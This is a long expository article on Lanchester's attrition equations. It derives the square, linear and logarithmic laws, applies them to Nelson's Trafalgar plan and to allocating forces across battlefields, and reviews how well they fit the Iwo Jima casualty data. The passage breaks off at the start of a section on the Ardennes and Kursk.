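# Lanchester's attrition laws and the weight of numbers in conflict

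## What the attrition laws say

Lanchester's laws are a small family of equations for attrition, the loss of fighting units through combat over time. Each law predicts the winner and the number of survivors from the number of units on each side and their effectiveness, which is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. Under the best-known law, the square law, doubling a force's numbers makes it four times as strong, while doubling the effectiveness of every unit makes it only twice as strong. This result depends on how the two sides fight. Under the equations for other kinds of fighting, numbers matter less or not at all.

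The laws are named after Frederick Lanchester, a British car and aircraft engineer, who published the square law in the journal *Engineering* on 2 October 1914. At least two others derived it independently. Jehu Chase, then a US Navy lieutenant, worked it out for warships in 1902, in a short staff paper that the Navy kept classified until 1972. Osipov derived the same law in five articles in a Russian military journal in 1915 and checked it against 38 battles. The articles are translated in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (Osipov, 1995), whose translators, Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, think he knew nothing of Lanchester's work. The Dupuy Institute (2017), which studies military history, agrees that he probably worked independently, but credits him with an exponent of 3/2 and no square law. His articles contain both the square law, which he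 derived from theory, and the 3/2 exponent, which fitted the battles best. Fowler (1995), in *De Physica Belli*, weighs the rival claims and keeps Lanchester's name for the laws, partly because so few people could have read Chase or Osipov.

### The square law

Call the forces Red and Green, with R and G units still fighting. Each Red unit destroys r Green units per unit of time, and each Green unit destroys g Red ones. Suppose that both sides use aimed fire: every unit shoots at a target it has located, and shifts to a new one as soon as it has destroyed the last. Nobody then runs short of things to shoot at, and a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

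dR/dt = -gG

dG/dt = -rR

The left-hand side of each line is the speed at which that force changes in size, and the minus sign means that it shrinks.

Osipov worked through an example by hand in which 1,000 riflemen fight 800, and each man removes enemies at a rate of one every 25 intervals of time. In the first interval the larger force loses 32 men and the smaller loses 40, which leaves 968 against 760. In the second the losses are 30 and 39, which leaves 938 against 721. The larger force began with an advantage of 1.25 to 1 and now has 1.30 to 1. Because it loses fewer men from a larger total, its advantage grows, which further reduces its losses. If they fight until the smaller force is eliminated, 600 of the 1,000 remain.

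There is a quicker way to that 600, which is to get rid of time. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

dG/dR = rR / gG

and so gG dG = rR dR. Integrating both sides gives gG²/2 on the left and rR²/2 plus a constant on the right. Multiply by two, collect the terms, and the result is

rR² - gG² = constant

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls rR² and gG² the fighting strengths of the two sides. Both shrink during the battle, but the difference between them, rR² - gG², stays constant, so its sign determines which side can win. If it is positive, rR² always exceeds gG², so G can reach zero but R cannot, and only Red can win. If it is negative, only Green can win. If it is zero, the two forces shrink in proportion and neither ever completely destroys the other. For Osipov's riflemen, r and g are equal and can be left out, so the difference is 1,000² - 800² = 360,000,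 the square of 600.

Strictly, this shows that Green cannot win, and not yet that Red does. For that one needs the solution in time, which Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021), in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, set out along with the laws themselves. With R₀ and G₀ for the numbers at the start, Red's strength at time t is

R(t) = R₀ cosh(√(gr) t) - G₀ √(g/r) sinh(√(gr) t)

and Green's is the same with the letters exchanged. (Cosh and sinh are half the sum and half the difference of a growing and a shrinking exponential.) Osipov's smaller force reaches zero after about 27 intervals. Whoever runs the equations has to stop them there. Left alone, they push the losing army below zero, and the winning army, now under fire from a negative number of enemies, begins to grow.

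### The linear law

Lanchester contrasted this kind of fighting with the battles of antiquity, where a man with a sword could reach only the man in front of him. Treat such a battle as a row of duels. At any moment the number of duels, D, equals the size of the smaller force, and the surplus men on the other side stand behind and wait for a place. Each duel costs Red g units per unit of time and costs Green r:

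dR/dt = -gD

dG/dt = -rD

Divide as before and D cancels. What remains is dG/dR = r/g, a fixed number, and so

rR - gG = constant

Fighting strength is now effectiveness times numbers, not effectiveness times numbers squared. A side that brings up more men has more of them waiting their turn to fight, which does let it win in the end, but not faster or with fewer losses.

The same law comes out of a very different sort of battle. Suppose that each side knows roughly where the enemy is but cannot see him, and shells the whole zone. This is area fire. The number of hits depends on how many guns are firing and also on how many targets happen to be lying about in the zone, so both numbers enter:

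dR/dt = -gRG

dG/dt = -rRG

Here g and r are rates per gun per target, so they are not the same quantities as before. Dividing one equation by the other cancels the product RG, and rR - gG is again constant. A force that shrinks to half its size fires half as many shells, but it also takes half as many hits from each enemy gun, and the two effects offset each other.

Unlike aimed fire, area fire depends on the size of the target zone, so MacKay divides each side's effectiveness by the area over which the enemy has spread. A force that disperses over twice the area therefore halves the enemy's fighting strength. This is a reason to hide tanks along the edge of a wood and make the enemy guess where they are.

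Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2016), in *Dispersed combat as mass action with finite search*, point out that duels and shelling are different processes. When Green is the smaller side in a row of duels, both sides' losses depend only on Green's numbers, whereas under shelling they depend on the product of the two sides' numbers. Both processes still follow the linear law, because it holds whenever the ratio of the two loss rates stays fixed as the numbers change.

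### A thousand against five hundred

If 1,000 Red units fight 500 Green units of equal quality until one side is destroyed, Red wins under both laws but loses fewer units under the square law. Under that law, the number of Red survivors is the square root of 1,000² - 500², which is 866. Red loses 134 units and destroys 500, an exchange ratio (Red's losses divided by Green's) of 0.27. Under the linear law, Red has 1,000 - 500 = 500 survivors and an exchange ratio of 1.

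The winner's losses matter if there is another battle to come. Suppose a second Green force of 500 arrives just after the first has been destroyed. Fowler calculates that under the square law the 866 survivors destroy this force too, and 707 of them are left. The army of 1,000 has then destroyed 1,000 equally good opponents and lost only 293, because the opponents arrived in two halves. Under the linear law the second battle is 500 against 500, and neither side wins. The square law thus provides the arithmetic behind the old advice to concentrate one's own force and divide the enemy's, which Lanchester illustrated with Nelson's plan for Trafalgar.

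According to MacKay, a force that has to fight in N equal parts, one after another, has only one Nth of its original fighting strength. The loss comes from units standing idle while others fight, not from the division itself. If both armies were split in half and the halves fought two identical battles at the same time, the outcome would be the same as in a single battle.

Under the square law, a Green side outnumbered 3 to 1 wins if gG² is greater than r(3G)², that is, if g is more than 9 times r. Under the linear law it wins if gG is greater than r(3G), so g need only be more than 3 times r. If g is between 3 and 9 times r, Green wins under the linear law but loses under the square law. For example, suppose 100 Greens, each five times as effective as a Red, face 300 Reds. In duels, Green wins with 40 units left. In the open, with aimed fire on both sides, Red wins with 200 left. If the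 Greens are ten times as effective, they win under both laws, with 70 survivors under the linear law and 32 under the square law.

Tactics can change the result without any change in quality. In an example of MacKay's, Green is outnumbered 2 to 1 but is three times as effective. Under the square law Green loses, because it would have to be more than four times as effective to win. But if Green can fight the Reds in two equal halves, one after the other, it wins and keeps nearly 60% of its force.

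### The numbers exponent

The square and linear laws are two cases of one formula, which MacKay takes from an analyst named Bracken:

dR/dt = -g R^q G^p

dG/dt = -r G^q R^p

The exponent p measures how strongly a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers, and q how strongly they depend on its own. Dividing the second line by the first gives

dG/dR = (r/g) × R^(p-q) / G^(p-q)

so that g G^(p-q) dG = r R^(p-q) dR. Integration raises each power by one, and the conserved quantity is

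r R^α - g G^α = constant, where α = 1 + p - q

This α, the numbers exponent, is the power to which a side's numbers are raised when calculating its fighting strength. A side outnumbered n to 1 needs more than n^α times the enemy's effectiveness to win.

| Law | p | q | Numbers exponent | What stays constant | Effectiveness needed when outnumbered 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 2 | rR² - gG² | more than 9 times |
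| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | rR - gG | more than 3 times |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 | 0 | r ln R - g ln G | any advantage at all |

The exponent for the linear law is 1 + 1 - 1 = 1. MacKay mistakenly prints it as 0, although his own derivation of the law agrees with 1. Exponents need not be whole numbers. Osipov's 3/2 would put the last column at about 5.2 times, and later attempts to fit p and q to the daily losses of particular battles have produced widely varying values.

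In the logarithmic law, p = 0 and q = 1, so the equations become dR/dt = -gR and dG/dt = -rG. A side's losses depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's, so extra units give the enemy more targets without increasing the enemy's losses. The law gets its name because α is zero, where the usual rule for integrating powers fails and the integral of 1/R is a logarithm. Each side loses a constant fraction of its remaining units per unit of time, and the less effective side loses the larger fraction, whatever its initial size.

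There is some evidence that parts of battles resemble the logarithmic law, though it is hard to see why an army would fight that way. Peterson (1967), in *On the "Logarithmic Law" of Attrition and its Application to Tank Combat*, studied engagements in north-west Europe in the Second World War in which one tank met several. The first kill in an engagement seemed to follow the logarithmic law and the second came closer to the square law, but the data did not extend beyond that. Plausibly, a larger group mostly gives the enemy more chances to see it before the first shot, and its extra guns matter only afterwards. Peterson also mentions that H. K. Weiss found that losses in the very largest battles of the American Civil War tended to follow the logarithmic law, which would need a different explanation.

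The two sides' losses can follow different laws. If Red can see Green but Green can only shell the bushes where Red is hiding, Green's losses follow the square law and Red's follow the linear law, a combination called the mixed law.

### What the equations take for granted

In their basic form the equations rest on five assumptions:

- every unit can engage the enemy from start to finish
- effectiveness stays constant
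- nobody retreats
- nobody receives reinforcements
- space does not matter

The laws also treat the units on a side as identical and ignore chance, which decides many fights between small forces. These assumptions are never quite true, and some cause larger errors than others.

Take the first. Pincombe and colleagues replaced it with a limit on what each unit can see. Let every Green unit keep watch over a patch of ground of area a, on a battlefield of area A with R Reds scattered across it at random. The chance that any one Red is outside the patch is 1 - a/A, and the chance that all of them are is (1 - a/A)^R. So the number of Greens with something to shoot at is, on average,

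G × [1 - (1 - a/A)^R]

and this takes the place of G in the equation for Red's losses. With plenty of Reds about, the bracket is close to 1 and the square law returns. With few Reds and small patches, the bracket is close to aR/A, so Red's losses depend on R times G, and that is the linear law. Against 100 Reds, a Green unit that can survey 4.6% of the battlefield is within 1% of the square law, and one that can survey 2.3% is about 10% short of it. So soldiers can be aiming carefully at individual targets and still fight under the linear law, if the landscape is big and empty enough. A battle can also slide from one law towards the other as the field thins out.

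Many units in a real army drive trucks or repair engines instead of firing, which makes the units that do fire more effective. In MacKay's simplest version, where a fighter's effectiveness is proportional to the number of support troops behind him, an army is strongest when half its people are in support.

The assumption that nobody retreats has little effect on who wins, even though it looks like the worst of the five. Osipov reckoned that armies give up after losing about 20% of their men, and in all but eight of the 107 historical battles that Fowler plots, both sides kept at least 60% of their starting strength. But if both sides give up after losing the same fraction, the one with the greater fighting strength still wins, because at every moment it loses a smaller fraction of its force.

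Under the square law, the exchange ratio depends on when the battle ends. If Green quits after losing 100 units in the 1,000 against 500 example, Red has lost 46 units under the square law and 100 under the linear law. The square-law exchange ratio is then 0.46, compared with 0.27 in a fight to the finish. Because 0.46 is closer to the linear law's ratio of 1, the square law is much harder to detect in casualty records from short battles.

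The equations assume constant effectiveness for simplicity, but troops tire, dig in and run low on ammunition. Pincombe and colleagues note that the coefficients hold steady only for short periods over small areas. Reinforcement is a more serious problem because it adds a positive term to one of the equations. The quantity rR² - gG² then no longer stays constant, so one can't predict the winner from the starting numbers alone. The equations also ignore limits on space, so they allow a thousand units to all fire at the last survivor, however narrow the valley. In practice, units crowd one another, and each additional unit adds less than the one before.

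Units that differ in quality call for some care in the counting. Planners sometimes convert everything into a common currency: 1,000 troops and 20 tanks, with each tank worth 30 men, make 1,600. MacKay shows that squaring this figure is a mistake. The right fighting strength under the square law is the total number of units squared, times their average effectiveness, which here comes to 1,020 × 1,600, or about 1.6 million. Squaring 1,600 gives about 2.6 million. The shortcut treats a tank as 30 separate targets for the enemy to work through, when it is one. (MacKay's version has the opposite bias, if anything, since it makes a tank no harder to knock out than a man.)

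Counting platoons instead of soldiers does not change which side wins, unless men gain something by fighting as a group, for instance by guarding each other's backs. If Green is counted in platoons of N men, its numbers fall by a factor of N and the effectiveness of each unit rises by the same factor. Red also needs N times as long to destroy one Green unit. Under the square law, both sides' fighting strengths are then divided by N, so the sign of the difference between them, which determines the winner, stays the same.

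## Trafalgar: dividing the enemy's fleet

Lanchester's fullest historical example of the square law is the plan Admiral Horatio Nelson wrote on 9 October 1805 for the Battle of Trafalgar, where a British fleet met a larger French and Spanish one later that month. Lanchester worked through the plan in an article dated 9 October 1914, which became part of his book *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916).

Until the 1780s, Lanchester writes, fleets usually fought in parallel lines, ship against ship, and the larger fleet's surplus ships doubled up on the enemy's rear. Such a battle is close to a series of duels, so the linear law should roughly apply. Nelson planned instead to break the enemy's line and overwhelm part of it before the van (the leading ships) could turn back to help. Lanchester thought the square law would then be nearly right. Naval gunners always aim at a particular ship, and the guns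 of the time had enough range for several ships to fire at one, at least when the odds were no worse than 2 to 1.

### The sums

Nelson expected to have 40 ships against 46. In Lanchester's reading of the plan, two columns of 16 attack the rear half of the enemy's line, which is 23 ships, while a third column of 8 keeps the other 23 busy. If all the ships are equally good, effectiveness drops out and only the squares matter:

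British: 32² + 8² = 1,088

Enemy: 23² + 23² = 1,058

The British lead by 30 when the sums of squares are compared, and the square root of 30 is about 5½, so they finish with the equivalent of five or six ships. In a single battle of 40 British ships against 46, the squares are 1,600 and 2,116, so the enemy wins with about 23 ships left.

Adding the squares works because the plan amounts to three battles. In the first, the 32 ships destroy the 23 they face and have a squared strength of 32² - 23² = 495 left, equal to that of about 22 ships. In the second, the enemy's van of 23 destroys the eight ships facing it and has 23² - 8² = 465 left, also equal to about 22 ships. In the third, the two sets of survivors meet, and the survivors of the 32 have an advantage of 495 - 465 = 30 in squared strength.

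By the same equations, the van finishes off the eight British ships in about 40% of the time that the main fight takes. If it then joined the main fight at once, the result would be the same as in the single battle, with 23 enemy ships left. This is because, while every ship has a target, each fleet's total losses depend only on how many enemy ships are firing, however the ships pair off. So the whole British gain comes from the time the van spends without a target after its victory. Lanchester's reason for expecting such a delay is that turning a line of sailing ships in a light wind could take hours.

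Under the linear law, the plan gains nothing. The main column would end its fight with 9 ships and the enemy's van with 15. When these survivors fought each other, the enemy would win with 6 ships left, the same number as in a single battle.

### What Nelson wrote

Nelson's plan is less tidy than Lanchester's version. The memorandum, included in Nelson's *Letters and Dispatches*, divides the enemy unequally, with 20 ships supposed to remain "untouched" and 26 under attack. It also gives the eight fast ships a different job, as part of the main attack. They were to cut the line two, three or four ships ahead of the centre, to make sure of reaching the enemy's commander-in-chief. Nelson expected to win there before the enemy's van could arrive, and then to have most of his fleet ready to meet the other 20 ships.

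On these numbers the British do much better. Their 40 ships defeat the first 26 enemy ships and have about 30 left, which then defeat the remaining 20, leaving about 23 British ships.

| Arrangement | British strength | Enemy strength | Ships left under the square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single battle, 40 against 46 | 1,600 | 2,116 | 23 enemy |
| Lanchester's reading: 32 against 23, and 8 against 23 | 1,088 | 1,058 | 5 or 6 British |
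| Nelson's memorandum: 40 against 26, then against 20 | 1,600 | 1,076 | 23 British |

Lanchester was struck that 32 is almost exactly 23 times the square root of 2, the ratio of superiority a fleet needs to beat two equal enemies in turn. He suggested that Nelson, if he did not know the square law, must have had some equivalent way of calculating. The memorandum gives little support to this, because a note in its margin, printed in WTJ's *Nelson's Letters and Dispatches*, sets the British superiority over the ships they cut off at only a quarter, not 41%. Nelson clearly understood that he should beat one part of the enemy before the other could join in, but this does not show that he had a formula. In the same memorandum, he told captains who could not make out the signals to fight a duel by laying their ships alongside an enemy's.

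The battle involved fewer ships than Nelson had planned for, with 27 British ships against 33 enemy ships. The British attacked in two columns instead of the planned three, and the wind was so light that the enemy's van could not have arrived in time. The British won, and Nelson was killed.

It is hard to say how much of the victory came from concentration. Under the square law, the British would win a single battle of 27 ships against 33 if each of their ships were more than (33/27)², or about 1.5, times as effective as an enemy ship. Lanchester agreed that the British had better seamanship and gunnery, but thought it "extremely doubtful" that this alone would have saved them. He had no measurement of how much better they were, so Trafalgar illustrates the square law well but is poor evidence for it.

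### Beating an enemy in parts

The same sums account for MacKay's outnumbered Greens, who lose to the whole Red force but beat its two halves in turn. Take 100 Greens and 200 Reds, with r = 1 and g = 3. Against the whole Red force,

rR² - gG² = 200² - 3 × 100² = 10,000

and Red wins with 100 units left. Now let Green fight two groups of 100 Reds, one after the other. Green starts with a strength of 3 × 100² = 30,000. The first battle costs it 100² = 10,000, which leaves 20,000, or 82 units. The second costs another 10,000 and leaves 58.

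The same reasoning shows why fighting in N parts divides a force's strength by N. If R Reds arrive in N equal groups, each group has a strength of r(R/N)², and Green's strength falls by that amount each time it destroys one. After N battles Green has lost

N × r(R/N)² = rR²/N

which is one Nth of the strength that Red would have had in a single battle. Equal parts are the worst case for the divided side, because for a fixed total they make the sum of the squares as small as possible.

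In the extreme case, a thousand Reds who arrive one at a time have a strength of 1,000²/1,000 = 1,000, about the same as 32 Reds who arrive together. Their strength grows in proportion to their numbers, as it does under the linear law. The equations are crude for single units, but the direction of the effect is right. Lanchester drew the same conclusion about small detachments that run into a very large force, though only in the open. It does not hold for a small force that is hidden or dug in.

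An army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 that it meets in turn, because 5² = 4² + 3². If the two join first, they are nearly twice as strong as it is, 49 to 25. Lanchester used the same arithmetic to calculate that if Britain split its battle fleet into two equal squadrons too far apart to help each other, it would need about 40% more ships to be as safe as before. He therefore approved of the single Grand Fleet that Britain had in 1914.

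### Several battlefields at once

Nelson could use his ships twice, but some commanders must divide their units among several distant places at the start and cannot move them afterwards. *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) treats this problem in general form. In its model, the enemy's numbers on each battlefield are fixed and known. Each battlefield has a threshold, the smallest force that can destroy all the enemies there.

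Suppose the aim is to destroy as many enemies as possible. Slavík and Švígler prove that under the square law the best plan gives every battlefield either nothing or exactly its threshold, with at most one exception, which gets whatever is left over. The reason is that below the threshold each extra unit achieves more than the one before. With equal effectiveness, x Reds who attack G Greens and lose destroy

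G - √(G² - x²)

of them. Fifty Reds destroy only 13 out of 100 Greens, while 100 Reds destroy them all. So if there are 100 Greens in each of two places, 100 Reds who split evenly destroy 27, and 100 Reds who stay together destroy 100.

Choosing which battlefields to fill is harder. Say there are 60, 50 and 40 Greens in three places, and 90 Reds of equal quality. If the Reds send 60 units against the largest group, they have 30 left over and can destroy about 74 Greens in total at best. If they instead attack the groups of 50 and 40, they use all 90 units and destroy 90 Greens. With a long list of battlefields, the commander has to find out whether some of the thresholds add up to exactly the number of units available. Slavík and Švígler use this classic hard problem in computer science to prove that the allocation problem is NP-hard. A fast method for every case would therefore also solve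 a large class of other problems thought to have no fast method.

In practice, this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. When all the numbers are whole, Slavík and Švígler's exact method takes on the order of n²R steps for n battlefields and R units. For 20 battlefields and 1,000 units, that is about 400,000 steps, which a computer completes in well under a second. Under the linear law there is no difficulty, because the commander can rank the battlefields by how effective the Reds are there relative to the Greens and fill them in that order.

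The best way to divide a force depends as much on the commander's aim as on which attrition law applies. If 95 Reds face separate groups of 100 and 40 Greens, they destroy the most enemies by all attacking the 100. They destroy 69 of them but are wiped out, although they could easily have beaten the 40. To win on as many battlefields as possible, a commander should start with the lowest threshold and work upwards. If the whole force must fight and the aim is to have the most survivors, everyone should go to the battlefield with the lowest threshold. To win everywhere under the square law, the commander should divide the force in proportion to the thresholds. None of these rules accounts for an enemy who sees the allocation and moves in response.

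### Forces of unlike units

Before adding unlike units together, one has to decide what counts as a unit. Lanchester counts men on land, batteries in an artillery duel, capital ships at sea and aircraft in air combat. The enemy aims at each of these as a single target, so a ship with many guns is still one unit, though a more effective one.

His example of a machine gun shows why this matters. Suppose that one man with a machine gun does as much damage as 16 riflemen. The number n of gunners who can replace 1,000 riflemen is given by

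16n² = 1,000²

and so n = 250. Each gunner replaces only four riflemen, because the enemy concentrates on him the fire that it would have spread over four men, and he lasts a quarter as long. Anyone who first turned the gunners into riflemen, at 16 each, and squared afterwards would think that 63 gunners were enough.

Homer-Dixon's *A Common Misapplication of the Lanchester Square Law* (1987) criticised some military teaching for this mistake. The same mistake produced the inflated figure for 1,000 troops and 20 tanks, with each tank counted as 30 men.

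Lanchester made the opposite error. For a fleet of unlike ships, he proposed taking the square root of each ship's strength, adding up the roots and squaring the sum. This agrees with the square law when all the ships are the same, but otherwise it always gives too low a figure. For the troops and tanks, it gives (1,000 + 20 × √30)², or about 1.23 million, instead of the correct 1.63 million. MacKay credits the correction to Lepingwell's *The Laws of Combat?* (1987).

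The correct rule follows from an assumption about where the enemy shoots. Let Green have G₁ units of effectiveness g₁ and G₂ units of effectiveness g₂, with G = G₁ + G₂, and let Red spread its fire evenly over all of them:

dR/dt = -(g₁G₁ + g₂G₂)

dG₁/dt = -rR × G₁/G

dG₂/dt = -rR × G₂/G

Both types then shrink by the same fraction, so the mix never changes and neither does the average effectiveness. Green behaves like a uniform force of average units, and the quantity that stays constant is

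rR² - (g₁G₁ + g₂G₂)(G₁ + G₂)

This is the rule that gives 1,600 × 1,020 for the troops and tanks.

A sensible enemy, though, would shoot at the tanks first instead of spreading its fire evenly. Suppose each Red unit is as effective as one of the soldiers and can destroy a tank as quickly as it can kill a man. The Reds then need 1,278 units to beat the mixed force if they fire evenly, 1,026 if they destroy all the tanks first, and 1,488 if they leave the tanks until last. The strength of a mixed force therefore depends partly on what its opponent chooses to shoot at, so no formula based on the force alone can be right in every case.

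Researchers still disagree about how to model that choice. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021) recounts a 2005 objection by Kaup and colleagues that models of mixed forces do not describe real combat unless they allow for the sudden shift of fire when one type of unit runs out. Later models differ over how far a commander can redirect fire once the battle has begun. Slavík and Švígler cite a 2009 paper by MacKay in which, under certain conditions, the best policy is to destroy the enemy's unit types one at a time in a fixed order.

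## Iwo Jima: the best-known confirmation of the square law

A proper test of the square law requires figures for the forces' losses during a battle, not only at the end. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, found such figures for the Battle of Iwo Jima, in which US forces captured a small Japanese island in February and March 1945. He concluded that the equations applied, and his paper became the standard evidence for the square law.

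The battle fit the equations' assumptions unusually well. The Japanese garrison received no reinforcements and could not withdraw. It had more than 20,000 deeply entrenched men, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Iwo Jima Amphibious Epic*, and they fought almost to the last man. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima Data*, adds that the fighting was continuous and that the two sides never switched roles as attacker and defender. He calls this kind of battle extremely rare.

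The US Marine Corps also recorded how many Americans were killed, wounded or missing each day. MacKay suspects that such records rarely exist for battles that meet the square law's assumptions, because the constant slaughter it assumes makes accurate records hard to keep.

### From casualty lists to coefficients

Engel's version of the battle begins with 54,000 American troops against 21,500 Japanese. Another 6,000 Americans land on day 3 and 13,000 on day 6, which makes 73,000 in all. He took the number of Japanese to be zero after 36 days. With the Americans as Red and the Japanese as Green, his equations are those of the square law, except that the American one gains a term P(t) for the troops who land on day t:

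dR/dt = P(t) - gG

Here r and g are rates per soldier per day. Engel had no daily figures for the Japanese, so he found the two coefficients one after the other.

He began with r. If every American removes r Japanese a day, total Japanese losses must equal r times the sum of the daily American strengths. Over the 36 days that sum is about 2.03 million soldier-days, so

r = 21,500 / 2,030,000 = 0.0106

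With r he could calculate how many Japanese should have been left after each day, by subtracting 0.0106 for every American in action that day. By this calculation, the Japanese lose about 570 men on the first day and have about 4,500 left after 28 days.

The second coefficient follows in the same way from the American losses. For this step Engel stopped at day 28, when the US command declared the island secure, because he thought that the fighting after that was of a different kind. By then the Americans had lost about 20,300 men. The calculated Japanese strengths add up to about 373,000 soldier-days, and so

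g = 20,300 / 373,000 = 0.0544

On average, therefore, each American put one Japanese soldier out of action every 94 days, and each Japanese soldier put one American out of action every 18 days. This makes a defender about five times as effective as an attacker, which is plausible for men who had spent months preparing caves, bunkers and minefields.

Engel then used both coefficients to calculate the number of Americans still in action each day, plotted the results alongside the actual figures, and judged by eye that they agreed. For example, the equations give 1,170 American losses on the first day, when the actual number was 1,161.

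### Later checks

Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's “A Verification of Lanchester's Law”*, repeated the analysis with revised data. He mainly changed the timing of the first day's landings, because he thought Engel's was unrealistic for an assault from the sea. He measured the fit with Theil's inequality coefficient, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for the worst possible. The square law still fitted closely, so the result evidently does not depend on exactly when the troops came ashore.

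Stymfal returned to Engel's data with a computer and tried other laws as well. For each law, he simulated the battle with many pairs of coefficients and kept the pair that best matched the American strengths. He measured the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

| Model | Numbers exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Square law, Engel's coefficients | 2 | 0.9937 |
| Square law, best coefficients | 2 | 0.9944 |
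| Linear law, best coefficients | 1 | 0.9027 |
| Logarithmic law, best coefficients | 0 | 0.9414 |
| Free exponents, best at p = 1.05 and q = 0 | 2.05 | 0.9946 |

The best-fitting square law has coefficients of 0.0532 and 0.0105, almost the same as Engel's. For the last row, Stymfal also let the exponents p and q of the general formula vary between 0 and 1.5. The best pair was very close to the square law's 1 and 0, but a wide range of the more than 10,000 pairs he tried also gave an R² above 0.99.

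He also calculated the Japanese coefficient g for each day, dividing that day's American losses by the number of Japanese in Engel's model. It should have been constant, but it was about 0.09 on the second day and 0.015 on the fourteenth, and it drifted downwards over the 36 days. Nearly all of this drift comes from the last week. The first 29 days show no significant trend, which gives some support to Engel's decision to leave the last week out. The drift may not be real, because if fewer Japanese were left towards the end than Engel calculated, each of them was more effective than these figures suggest.

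### Why so good a fit proves little

These models are fitted to the number of Americans still in action, a running total that fell by only about 1% on an average day. Its two largest changes are the landings, which every model includes as known facts. Any model that removes roughly the right number of men will therefore produce a curve of about the right shape. For example, a model in which the Americans lose 580 men every day, however many are fighting on either side, has an R² of about 0.91 on the same data, slightly better than the linear law's.

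Stymfal's R² is also a lenient measure, because it is the squared correlation between the real and calculated curves. Being wrong by the same amount every day doesn't lower a model's R². His linear-law curve runs below the real American strengths and his logarithmic one mostly above them, yet both have an R² above 0.9.

Predicting each day's losses is much harder. Hartley (1990), in *Confirming the Lanchestrian Linear-Logarithmic Model of Attrition*, tried to do so for the first 28 days, measuring fit with a version of R² adapted to the missing Japanese figures. The square law had an R² of 0.48, and his own rival law, which lies between the linear and the logarithmic laws, had an R² of 0.41. He judged the two fits comparable and neither exceptionally good.

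The coefficients also depend on the source of the casualty figures. The records Hartley used gave 0.0116 and 0.0623, about 10% and 15% higher than Engel's. The daily figures in Stymfal's data add up to about 20,900 American losses, while RealClearHistory's *'Detailed Planning and Violent Execution'* (2023) gives 24,053 casualties for the assault units.

A more serious problem is that there are no daily figures for the Japanese. Under Stymfal's best logarithmic law, the garrison loses more than half of its remaining men every day. Fewer than 200 are alive after a week, yet the Americans go on losing 1% of their force a day for another month. Nothing like this happened, but the model still has an R² of 0.94 because the R² is calculated only from the American curve.

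Hartley had one figure for Japanese strength partway through the battle, an estimate that 2,000 troops were left on day 28. Engel's coefficients give more than twice as many.

The linear law's low R² is also partly due to an assumption about how many Japanese were left at the end of the battle. Under that law a force shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, so Stymfal required the model to end with no more than 200 Japanese. To reach that limit in time, the model has to start with very heavy losses on both sides, including about 2,700 Americans on the first day, more than twice the real number. A higher limit would allow smaller early losses. Stymfal says he chose 200 more or less arbitrarily and recommends trying other values, particularly for the linear law.

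Fitting the coefficients freely removes much of the remaining difference between the laws. The linear law's formula for American losses has an extra factor R, the number of Americans in action, but R stayed between about 51,000 and 66,000 throughout the battle. Multiplying by a nearly constant number has almost the same effect as choosing a larger g. The two laws differ mainly in how fast the Japanese force shrinks, which nobody can check.

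It is unclear whether the square law should even apply to Iwo Jima. The Japanese could see the men they were shooting at, but the Americans often had to fire at defenders they could not see, and used artillery and naval guns on targets deep inside the island. If much of the American fire was area fire, the battle should follow the mixed law. Stymfal suggests fitting separate exponents for the two sides, though he warns that the missing Japanese figures would make such a model even more likely to fit by accident.

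There was also too little room for every American to fight. During the first four days, part of the force was capturing Mount Suribachi, at the southern end of the island. Under the square law, their absence should have weakened the attack in the north, but according to Stymfal it did no harm, because the front there had no space for more troops.

Johnson (1989), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, raises a different objection, that Engel tested the model on the same data he had used to estimate its coefficients. He also reports that Samz had complained in his doctoral dissertation, two years before publishing his favourable check, that Engel showed no adequate statistical relationship between the calculated and observed figures.

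Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, avoided Johnson's objection by predicting each day only from earlier ones. When they fitted the square law to all earlier days, R² was 0.93. With only the last two days it was 0.74, and with the last three 0.57. Even the 0.93 overstates the fit, because their formula counts a landing as a negative loss, so the two landings account for most of the variation. The average error when using all earlier days was 0.89% of the American force, or about 500 men, almost as many as the Americans lost on an average day. Liang and colleagues' own model predicts the American force from its recent strength and ignores the Japanese. Its average errors were smaller in all three cases.

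### What the reinforcements were worth

How much numbers mattered at Iwo Jima depends heavily on which law is used. Under the square law with Engel's coefficients, each Japanese soldier was five times as effective as an American, so the Japanese could have held out against 2.3 times their own number. The first 54,000 Americans outnumbered them 2.5 to 1 and would have won narrowly without reinforcements. About 23,000 Americans would have been left, with losses of nearly 31,000 instead of 21,000. By this calculation, the 19,000 reinforcements prevented about 10,000 American casualties.

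Under Stymfal's best linear law, the two coefficients are almost equal, so the Americans lose about one man for each Japanese loss, however many Americans are fighting. American losses come to about 21,500 with or without the reinforcements, which only shorten the battle. One would also need daily figures for Japanese losses to tell which account is closer to the truth.

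## The Ardennes, Kursk and Inchon: daily losses on both sides

Two databases compiled for the US Army give the losses on both sides for every day of the fighting, which are not available for Iwo Jima. One covers the Ardennes campaign, or Battle of the Bulge, which began with a surprise German offensive in Belgium and Luxembourg in December 1944. The other covers the southern half of the Battle of Kursk, in which the Germans attacked a bulge in the Soviet front in July 1943. Analysts used these figures to estimate both exponents in the general formula, p for the enemy's numbers and q for a side's own, and from them the numbers exponent, 1 + p - q. Different studies of one battle should roughly agree on this exponent if the laws described such battles well, but the estimates for Kursk alone run from about -1 to more than 5.

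### Turning an army into one number

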